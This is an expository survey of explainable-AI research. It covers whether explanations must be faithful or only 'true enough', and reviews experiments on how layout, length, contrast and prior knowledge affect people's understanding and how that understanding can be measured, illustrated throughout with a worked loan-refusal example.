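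Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because few explanations of complex models would pass an all-or-nothing test. This leaves open how faithful an explanation needs to be.

Even a faithful explanation may not give understanding. Rudin shows two heat maps of one photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They highlight almost the same parts of the picture. Each may accurately show which parts the network uses, but neither shows why the network assigned one label rather than the other.

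### Páez's case for dropping factivity

Like Rudin, Páez thinks that explanations of opaque models can't be strictly true, but he concludes that we should stop requiring truth. Science has many precedents for this. An engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge uses Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, but we would hardly say she can't understand the collapse. A subway map changes the distances between stations, but it helps passengers as long as it has the right lines, stations and intersections.

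Páez calls such models "true enough", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because its errors are irrelevant, or because it fails only in cases nobody cares about. Elgin adds that a model may be true enough for one purpose and not for another. Páez wants surrogates to be as faithful as possible, and he wants users to know where the surrogates fail.

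In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez suggests replacing the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He tests understanding much as Kuorikoski and Ylikoski do, by checking whether people can say what would happen if things were different.

The surrogate rule does poorly on this test. From it, the applicant would correctly infer that she would have got the loan with one missed payment instead of two, but she would also wrongly infer that a higher income would have made no difference. The experiments that Páez cites are disappointing too. In one, people who saw a system's rules became better at identifying the factor behind a piece of advice, but no better at predicting the system's advice in new situations. People who saw only counterfactuals improved at neither.

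Páez's standard also restores part of the truth requirement he wants to drop. If understanding consists in answering questions about the model correctly, the answers must be true even when the explanation contains falsehoods. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski themselves hold that understanding is factive. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the explanation itself must be true or only the conclusions people draw from it.

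He goes too far when he claims, against Erasmus and colleagues, that nobody can state a true explanation of a network's output, because nobody can verify which parameters produced it. Anyone who has the network's weights can read them and rerun the calculation. His other claim, that people can't connect those weights to the inputs in any way that means something to them, is more convincing.

Chirimuuta reaches a similar position from neuroscience, where she sees a trade-off between predicting neural activity and understanding it. She argues that an account of understanding that doesn't require truth explains this trade-off better. The trade-off would be puzzling if understanding simply increased with accuracy. Someone who thinks understanding does require truth could reply that a model may predict well without correctly describing how neurons work.

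### Are surrogates like the ideal gas law?

Critics sometimes accuse XAI methods of producing rationalizations, meaning respectable reasons found after a decision. Fleisher quotes Boris Babic and colleagues, who write that the results are "not necessarily the actual reasons" for a prediction and leave people with "ersatz understanding". He restates the objection as an argument that surrogates probably don't provide much understanding, because they perform a different calculation from the original model and sometimes give a different output.

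Fleisher accepts that surrogates have both defects but denies that the conclusion follows, because good scientific models have them too. An *idealization* is a part of a model that deliberately misrepresents its target. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, with R as a constant. It treats the molecules as if they didn't interact, although they do.

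The van der Waals equation accounts for interactions between molecules, which the ideal gas law ignores. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 27 °C, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. If we compress the gas to a quarter of a litre at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives about 98 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 61. The ideal gas law is therefore very useful to someone who knows not to use it at high pressures.

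Fleisher looks for three benefits that suggest a falsehood is an idealization rather than a mistake. The falsehood can make the model simple enough to follow. It can show what makes no difference, as the gas law does by setting interactions between molecules to zero. It can also leave out some real influences so that people can see another. For example, biologists' model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they help to isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

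He finds all three in LIME, which replaces a complex model with a weighted sum, gives unimportant inputs no weight and considers only small changes. A loan applicant can probably manage a small rise in income, so ignoring the effect of an enormous one does little harm.

This answers the claim that surrogates can never give real understanding, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate succeeds. Fleisher acknowledges that it is trivial to make a simple but false model, that LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same output, and that successful uses may be rare at present. The rule about two missed payments also sets the effect of income to zero, and a reader would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter. Unlike a physicist using the gas law, an applicant has no way of knowing when the rule fails.

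Páez points out in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that a surrogate represents another model, not the world. So the bank can look for exceptions by running that model on as many invented applicants as it likes, which is much easier than testing a gas under every possible condition.

### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Some idealizations fail badly. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing time, the model limited nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres of travel but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the limit. Falsehood alone can't be the problem, because the ideal gas law also contains a falsehood and still helps us understand gases.

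Sullivan proposes that researchers ask what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses and which values justify that kind. They should then test whether the method lives up to those values, and whether the people who receive the explanation can tell what it distorts. One common kind, minimalist idealization, keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only the rest. She offers three possible tests for it, where b is the original model and e the explanation:

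- *Map:* b(x) = e(x) for every input x.
- *Elimination:* the model's decision stays the same when we remove any of the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- *Prob:* the probability that a rule such as map or elimination holds is above some threshold t.

The surrogate rule fails the map condition because of the person with $100,000. It passes the probabilistic version on typical applicants if the threshold t is 80%, since it agrees with the model 90% of the time. Sullivan doubts that even 80% is enough to support a claim about causes. She adds that people may want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one, though a probable reason can be good enough for finding bugs.

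To test the rule by elimination, we remove the inputs it treats as irrelevant, income and years in the job. The bank's model can't run without them, so we replace them with the average applicant's $50,000 and three years. Changing only the income gives our applicant 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, and changing only the years gives her 8 − 6 + 3 = 5, so the bank still refuses. Changing both gives 10 − 6 + 3 = 7, and the bank approves. The rule predicts her refusal correctly but is wrong about what mattered. However, if we filled in zeros instead, the bank would refuse her every time and the rule would pass, so the test needs an agreed way of removing an input.

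Sullivan knew of no experiment that ran the elimination test on LIME or SHAP. She judges both methods at risk of failing it because other researchers have deliberately built models whose most important input these methods fail to reveal. The methods also don't pass the map test. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time.

Counterfactuals are true of the model by construction, but Sullivan argues that they can still mislead, because someone has to choose which of many to show. The right choice depends on what the explanation is for. If the applicant wants to understand the decision, a counterfactual may treat income and years in the job as independent, because the model does. A counterfactual meant as advice also has to hold in the real world. The model would approve her at $55,000, but if she gets that salary by changing employers,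 her years in the job drop to zero. Her score is then 11 − 6 + 0 = 5, and the bank refuses her again.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that link uncertainty, rather than complexity, limits how much people can learn about the world from a model. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. For the loan model, the missing evidence might be about whether people who have just changed jobs really repay less often.

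Sullivan suggests combining several imperfect explanations, much as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But more explanations can confuse people, so this approach may suit an auditor better than an applicant.

### Newer proposals

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows a different standard from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A theory has to be empirically adequate, which roughly means that it fits everything we can observe, but it doesn't have to be literally true about what we can't observe. If we treat the model's inputs and outputs as the observable part, this is stricter than "true enough", because the rule about missed payments fails as soon as the bank approves one person who has missed two. It is more lenient about the steps inside the model, because it requires only behavioural faithfulness, which means that the outputs match. That suits a debt adviser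 better than an applicant who wants to contest the actual reason.

Other authors worry less about truth than about usefulness. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), on identifying fake reviews, describes a dilemma in which explanations that reveal a model's internals can seem arbitrary to users, while the ones users like may have little to do with what the model did. This is a good argument against judging explanations by faithfulness alone. Faithfulness still matters, though, because a loan applicant who acts on an appealing but false reason may waste a year and still be refused.

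An explanation can deceive people without anyone intending it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, distinguishes intentional deception from unintentional deception, which can come from a method's limits or from people's own biases. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people trust explanations too readily, so even an explanation that follows the field's best practice can deceive them.

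### Which falsehoods are harmless?

A falsehood in an explanation is harmless for a person's purpose if replacing it with the truth would not change what they conclude or do.

| Purpose | Usually harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting typical decisions | The rule about two missed payments, if the adviser knows that it fails for high earners | The same rule, if many of the adviser's clients are high earners |
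| Contesting a refusal | Rounding the contributions | Naming an input that the model didn't use |
| Getting the loan next time | Saying that she needs $60,000, when $55,000 is enough | Saying that she needs only $50,000 |
| Checking for discrimination | A surrogate with some errors, as a source of suspicions to test | The same surrogate, as proof |

Small errors in an explanation can matter when a score is close to the threshold. Suppose the model subtracted 3.1 points for each missed payment, but the bank rounded this to 3 in its letter. For most applicants, the rounding wouldn't matter. But our applicant would conclude that correcting the March payment would bring her score to exactly 6, when it would be 8 − 3.1 + 1 = 5.9 and the bank would refuse her again.

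Advice based on a surrogate carries a similar risk. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a counterfactual calculated on a surrogate may not hold for the original model. According to the rule, anyone with two missed payments needs only one fewer. This is true for our applicant, but someone on $20,000 with the same record and one year in the job would still score only 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 with one fewer missed payment.

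The bank could avoid the falsehood by adding one word: "We usually refuse people with two or more missed payments." That is true, and it would help an adviser who has to make quick guesses. It would help our applicant much less, because she couldn't tell from it what would have made her an exception.

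## Which features of an explanation make it easier to understand?

A bank can write two accurate letters and find that applicants understand only one. The letters may differ in layout, length or which facts they include, and a letter that is clear to one applicant may confuse another. Experiments support less of the usual advice about these features than one might expect.

### Display and wording

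Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, propose a model of how people take in a visual explanation, a term they use for text and diagrams as well as pictures. They call it CUE, short for Cognitive Understanding of Explanations. It divides understanding into three processes and pairs each with a property of the explanation that supports it. Suppose the bank sends our applicant a bar chart of the contributions to her score:

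| Property of the explanation | Process in the reader | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility: how clearly people can see its parts | Perception | She can tell the bars and their labels apart |
| Readability: how easily people can process its content | Comprehension | She sees that missed payments lowered her score the most |
| Interpretability: how well it supports reasoning about the model | Interpretation | She works out that with one missed payment, like the average applicant, she would have scored 6 |

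The reader's goals and knowledge also matter. Someone reading a heat map of a photograph needs to know the chart convention that red marks the parts that counted towards the label. To judge whether those parts are a sensible basis for the label, they also need to know something about the subject and the model.

If CUE is right, trouble at an early stage should carry over to later ones. To test this, Labarta and colleagues varied the colours of heat maps. They showed 455 people 16 images, each with a heat map, and asked whether an AI system had classified each image correctly. Participants also rated their confidence, effort and efficiency. One of the three colour schemes, Cividis, is meant for people with colour vision deficiency, and 78 participants reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness.

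Mean accuracy was 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin, while mean confidence was 73%. Participants accepted about 70% of the system's correct classifications and 67% of its wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Together with the overall accuracy, these rates imply that about half of the classifications were correct.

Participants with impairments were about as accurate as the others, but felt less confident and reported more effort. The Cividis color scheme didn't close these gaps, and the gap in reported efficiency was about twice as large with it as with an ordinary blue, white and red scheme.

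Labarta and colleagues conclude that their results validate CUE, but the evidence is weak. Under CUE, poor legibility should have made interpretation worse, but participants were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The reported tests also compare people with and without impairments under each colour scheme, rather than comparing the schemes with one another. The study uses a confidence rating to measure comprehension, although people can feel sure of an explanation they have misread. CUE is still a useful list of places where an explanation can fail. For example, a colour-blind applicant who can't distinguish the bars in the bank's chart has a different problem from one who can see them but doesn't know what they measure.

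A little evidence on wording comes from pilot tests for another experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). People seemed to follow rules more easily on separate lines than in paragraphs. Printing the conditions in one colour and the results in another also helped.

### Length and new concepts

In their main experiments, Lage and colleagues measured what makes a set of rules hard to use. Participants read rules about which foods or medicines suited a particular alien. The rules were about aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether one would still be right if one fact changed. Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

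The table gives the estimated extra time for a correct answer, with a range where the food and medicine versions differed.

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each result | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds, which could be chance |

Adding new concepts slowed people down the most, and its effect on time was statistically significant in both versions. Adding lines or items had a significant effect in only one.

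A new concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. For example, the bank could define a "settled" applicant as someone with at least three years in the job and no more than one missed payment, and then write that settled applicants who earn $30,000 or more get the loan. Or it could spell out both conditions wherever they apply. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions, even though a defined term makes the rule shorter. Perhaps the definitions made the rules harder to scan, because readers had to find the definition and then return to the rule.

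This result probably applies better to applicants than to bank staff. Every question concerned a new alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a concept. An applicant who reads one letter has little chance either, but a loan officer who sees the word "settled" fifty times a day may well save time.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. People who skim a letter from their bank may make mistakes instead. Participants did make more errors, and usually took longer, when they had to say whether a changed fact would alter the answer than when they had to predict a recommendation. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would have got her the loan has to do this harder kind of reasoning, even when the rules she sees are short.

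### Showing how the model works

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they reveal. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the main comparison, everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used all eight facts for some participants and only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, for others. Some participants also saw the model's weights.

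Showing people a model's weights helped them predict its output only when there were few weights. People who saw two weights predicted it best, while those who saw eight did worse than people who saw none. On ordinary apartments, the people who saw two weights followed the model no more closely than people whose model used eight facts and had hidden weights, although participants would have made better estimates by simply following the model.

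The experiments also tested whether people noticed a serious error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than people who didn't. The number of facts in the model seemed to make little difference.

The difference appeared again when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who got no special help, but not for those who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

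Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who saw the weights had so many numbers to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment. They also note that in the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights guessed well, and may then have stayed close to a number that was too high. But the fourth experiment left out this guess, and the difference still appeared among people without a warning, so the guess can't fully explain it.

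A loan officer could make a similar mistake. If the screen shows "2 missed payments × −3 = −6", she may check the multiplication and not notice that one of the missed payments fell in the week of the transfer trouble. Hiding the weights would make it harder for her to predict the model's decisions. The experiments suggest that the bank should keep the weights and either add a note about the unusual payment or ask her to look at the file before she sees the score.

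### Contrast and selection

Advice about the content of explanations often draws on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. One of its main findings is that people want contrastive explanations. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which philosophers call the foil.

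The foil determines which facts belong in the answer. Suppose our applicant's sister also earns $40,000 and has missed two payments, but has been in her job for four years. She scores 8 − 6 + 4 = 6 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her sister, the answer is her short time in the job. If she asks why it refused her and not a colleague who differs only in having missed one payment instead of two, the answer is her second missed payment. Both answers are short because they leave out what the two people have in common.

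Miller also found that people rarely want every cause of an event. They select one or two, and their biases influence which ones. He adds that statistics alone make poor explanations. For example, few loan applicants would be satisfied to hear that "people with two missed payments often fail to repay" unless the bank also explained why that happens.

Most of this research concerns how people explain everyday events to each other, so its findings need testing on AI outputs. The results so far are mixed. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 people ranked six styles of explanation for an AI decision. Overall, they rated complete explanations, which listed all the causes, above contrastive and selective ones. For a refused loan, however, they preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had got the loan. This makes sense, because a refused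 applicant has an obvious alternative in mind. But the rankings measure only which explanations people liked and thought they understood.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compares contrastive and full explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. In a study of 104 people, participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, preferred the full version in two others, and showed no clear preference in the remaining two. People who read contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one of the six scenarios. That result could easily be luck, because six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one such result even if the explanations make no difference.

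There is better evidence that contrast helps people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Some received an AI recommendation with reasons for it. Others received a comparison between the recommended exercise and the one a person would probably have chosen, for example why running is better than Pilates for someone who wants to lose weight. Everyone then answered new questions without help. People who had seen the comparisons got 47% right, those who had seen only reasons for the recommendation got 39%, and those who had never had AI help got 32%.

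The choice of foil may have mattered too. People who saw a comparison with a random exercise got 41% right, though the difference from 47% wasn't quite statistically significant. While people still had AI help, the comparisons didn't make them more accurate or less likely to follow bad recommendations. And the test measured how well people could choose exercises, not how well they understood the AI system.

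Counterfactual explanations are closely related to contrastive ones, and for a yes-or-no decision the two are nearly the same. In a 2025 study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, people said they understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the input features. This may be partly because a counterfactual usually gives a single point, such as an income of $55,000, and people have to guess the outcome at other values.

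In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested counterfactuals that give a range instead of a single point. For our applicant, the range might be "any income from $55,000 to $200,000". The study's 236 participants estimated house prices after seeing an AI prediction. Those who also saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those who saw no explanation. Single-point counterfactuals and feature attributions did not significantly improve estimates.

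Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, though they call ranges superior. They also treat better price estimates as a sign of understanding, but people can improve their estimates simply by following a good prediction. When participants later had to guess what the AI system would predict for new houses, no kind of explanation helped significantly. Still, a range would at least show something that a single point doesn't, such as whether $60,000 would also be enough.

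### What people read into an explanation

Selecting a few facts makes an explanation shorter, but people may fill the gaps with their own assumptions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants were good at interpreting what explanations contained but bad at recognising what the explanations left unspecified. They drew the most unsupported conclusions from the kinds of explanation they understood best. Counterfactual explanations were harder to understand but misled fewer people.

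Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, tried to correct conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. They gave 316 people explanations of an AI system's decisions about credit card limits and then asked them ten questions. The right answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". For example, a feature attribution for one applicant doesn't show which input matters most for all applicants.

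People who saw only a feature attribution and a brief note about it answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly. A second group, who could first question a chatbot that pointed out what the attribution couldn't show, got 61.5% right. A third group got 76.0% right after using a chatbot that also supplied another explanation that did answer the question. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test.

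The 76.0% result is more impressive, because someone who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%. Both chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the first group, so practice may explain part of their advantage. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took about the same time.

In earlier interviews with nine people, Xuan and colleagues found that extra explanations alone didn't reliably correct a misreading. This supports Günther and colleagues' proposal that providers state an explanation's limits. If the bank tells our applicant how much each factor contributed to its decision, it could add that an average income alone wouldn't have got her the loan. This would make the letter longer, but it may prevent her from misreading it.

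### What the recipient already knows

CUE separates knowledge of charts from knowledge of the subject, and the two seem to help in different ways. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added text from a language model to charts of feature attributions. People with the least experience of XAI reported the largest gains in understanding, but these self-ratings don't show that they read the charts more accurately.

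Experience with explanations doesn't guarantee that people interpret them well. In the heat-map study by Labarta and colleagues, 58% of participants reported intermediate or advanced experience with XAI, yet participants overall did little better than chance. Truss and colleagues cite a study in which people with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. Xuan and colleagues cite another study that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

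Knowledge of the subject may be more useful because it lets people compare the explanation with something outside it. Truss and colleagues report that heat maps improved the work of specialists who looked for manufacturing defects or examined medical images. Specialists can tell whether a highlighted area contains a real defect, which a layperson can't do. Many people also know that three bathrooms are odd in a one-bedroom apartment, and our applicant knows that she paid in March. Neither fact is in the model, so people who know them can catch errors that they couldn't find by studying the weights.

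What people believe about a subject also affects which explanations they accept. In Ahn and Alikhani's study, about a fifth of participants justified their rankings by mentioning facts they considered important or unnecessary. In the loan scenario, they often named employment or income, and one wrote that "income matters". Such a person might easily accept a letter that gave income as the reason for our applicant's refusal, even though her missed payments lowered her score more. A bank that chose the wording its customers accepted most easily could therefore confirm what they already believed.

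## How can we test whether people have understood?

A customer may accept a letter and say that she understands it when she doesn't. To find out, the bank has to ask her for more than her opinion of the letter. Suppose it has sent our applicant the table of contributions. It could then test her in five ways:

| Measure | Question for the applicant | Ability it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "How well do you understand our decision, from 1 to 7?" | None directly, only how much she thinks she understands |
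| Predicting a new output | "Would we approve someone with $50,000, one missed payment and two years in the job?" | Predicting |
| Predicting the effect of a change | "What if you had earned $50,000?" | Predicting, in the form she needs to plan a change |
| Finding errors | "Is anything wrong with this decision?" | Assessing |
| Explaining in her own words | "Why did we refuse you?" | Explaining |

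These abilities are among the six that Speith and colleagues distinguish. Researchers call the second measure *forward simulation* and the third *counterfactual simulation*. Both measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the system's outputs.

In either kind of simulation, the right answer is whatever the model would do, even if the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a system that identifies birds, therefore scores naming the bird separately from predicting what the system will do. A participant can name the bird correctly and still fail to predict that the system will get it wrong. Similarly, an adviser who is good at judging who will repay a loan may be bad at predicting what the bank's model will do.

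### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-ratings are the cheapest measure, but people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later article on the effect, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
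2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

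One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one on the form. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, an applicant might give herself a 6 because she knows how to file a complaint. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know things they could easily look up or ask an AI system about.

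Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether explanations of AI outputs produce the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan website. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, and a table coloured each fact according to its SHAP contribution. Forty people took part with a researcher watching by video, and 107 did so alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

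| Stage | With a researcher | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the predictions | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The people who worked alone gave higher ratings after seeing the explanations, but their final ratings were lower than their initial ones. On the test, the supervised group got an average of 2.85 questions right and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have averaged 1.86, so both groups had learned something, though much less than their ratings suggested.

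Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the supervised group, which spent about 11 minutes on it, while the online group spent about 7. Asking a bank's customers to explain a decision to themselves may therefore not make them more realistic about how well they understand it unless they put some effort into the explanation.

Chromik and colleagues suspect that SHAP encourages the illusion because it hides interactions between inputs. For example, in the version of the loan model with the doubled penalty, we can't tell from our applicant's contribution of −4.5 for missed payments that the penalty depends on her time in the job. However, every group in the study saw explanations before taking the test, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence came from SHAP. The online participants already rated themselves above the middle of the scale when they had seen only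 predictions. The last drop may also be partly due to disappointment with a low score.

### Measuring the gain from an explanation

A prediction test has right and wrong answers, but a high score isn't enough to show that an explanation helped. Most people could guess that the bank would refuse someone with no income and nine missed payments. Researchers therefore compare results with and without explanations:

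gain in simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

Suppose the bank asks 200 people to predict one loan decision each. Half have studied decisions with explanations, and 70 of these 100 predict correctly. The other half have studied the same decisions without explanations, and 60 predict correctly. The gain is 10 percentage points.

Another 200 people would probably produce a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two independent groups is

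1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.13

or 13 points. The true gain could plausibly lie anywhere between −3 and 23 points, so the bank can't rule out that the explanations did nothing or even did some harm. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, and the bank could be fairly confident that the explanations helped.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured this gain for five kinds of explanation. They tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were:

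- LIME, which gives feature attributions.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that makes the same output very likely wherever it applies.
- A prototype, which is a similar case that the model knows.
- A path of small edits that leads to the opposite output.
- A combination of all four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and its output and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so nobody could do well by always giving the true answer.

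Of the ten combinations of method and data, only LIME on the census records produced a clear gain. It improved people's predictions by 11.25 points, with a margin of 8.83, so the true gain was probably between 2 and 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same predictions by type of test, only prototypes in the counterfactual test produced a clear gain, of 9.5 points with a margin of 8.6. With ten comparisons, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about 40%, so both gains need confirmation.

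The other results had margins of error too wide to show that the explanations failed. For film reviews, the combined explanation had an estimated gain of 3.8 points with a margin of 11.1, so it might have helped a great deal or made people do worse.

An explanation might not help people predict a new output if its rule doesn't cover the new input. In one case, Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" in a film review as the condition for the positive output. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and students learned nothing from it about the new output. Similarly, a rule about people who have missed two payments wouldn't help an applicant find out what would happen if she had missed one.

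Students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. They rated LIME and the combined explanation highest, although the combination produced no clear gain. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been slightly informative or not informative at all.

### Where explanations help and where they don't

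A larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), found clearer gains, but only for some tasks. It recruited 1,150 people and analysed data from about 240 for each of three image tasks. It compared six attribution methods, which mark the important parts of a picture: Saliency, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Occlusion and Grad-CAM. Each participant saw explanations from one method, an uninformative map or no explanation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images without seeing any explanation.

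The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Task | No explanation | Uninformative map | Best method | Methods significantly better than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 59% | 82% (Grad-CAM) | Grad-CAM, Occlusion, SmoothGrad |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% (Saliency, SmoothGrad) | Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 56% | 60% (Saliency) | None |

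The husky model relied on the background, as in the well-known snow example. A map that highlights the background shows people something unexpected that they can use at once. With the foxes, a map might highlight the ears without showing which feature of the ears matters. This is like telling our applicant that her income mattered but not whether it was too high or too low.

Colin and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two classes. The more similar they were, the less the maps helped. The maps' scores on a common automated measure of faithfulness didn't predict how useful they were. The similarity explanation is plausible, but three tasks are too few to establish it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports another study in which highlighted pictures didn't help people predict a system's answers, in that case to questions about images.

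### Explanations without content

The uninformative maps in this experiment test whether an explanation can help people learn even if it contains no information about the model. They marked the parts of a picture that tend to catch the eye, regardless of what the model had used. If explanations helped merely by making people pay attention, these maps should have helped too.

The safer conclusion is that wrong explanations don't improve prediction. With them, accuracy fell on two of the three tasks but rose slightly on the leaf task, so the results don't fully support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

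Explanations that barely help people predict an AI system's outputs may still leave them feeling that they understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people, in which one group saw heat maps that overlapped only 55% with the part of a curve that determined the output. This group predicted 52.5% of the outputs correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI system worked. A bank that relied on self-ratings might conclude that such maps had worked for more than a third of its customers.

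### When an explanation gives away the answer

Asking people to predict a system's output does not test their understanding if the explanation reveals that output. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because the output is also known as a label. For example, a debt adviser who reads a bank's letter to a client beginning "We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan" can predict the bank's decision without learning how the bank decides.

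The simplest remedy is to hide the explanations during the test. Hase and Bansal did this in their forward test, but some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. Colin and colleagues also hid the explanations but let participants look back at their examples during the test, so their test depended less on memory.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for tests in which the explanation stays visible. They count an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input. They calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two groups equal weight:

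adjusted score = (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations) ÷ 2

Suppose an adviser predicts 100 decisions from the applicants' details, first without the bank's letters and then with them. Eighty of the letters leak.

| Letters | Cases | Correct without the letter | Correct with the letter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 (60%) | 80 (100%) | +40 points |
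| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 90 (90%) | +30 points |

The ordinary gain is 30 points, but the adjusted score is (40 − 10) ÷ 2 = 15. The letters that don't announce the decision mislead him slightly, but this doesn't show in the ordinary gain because there are few of them.

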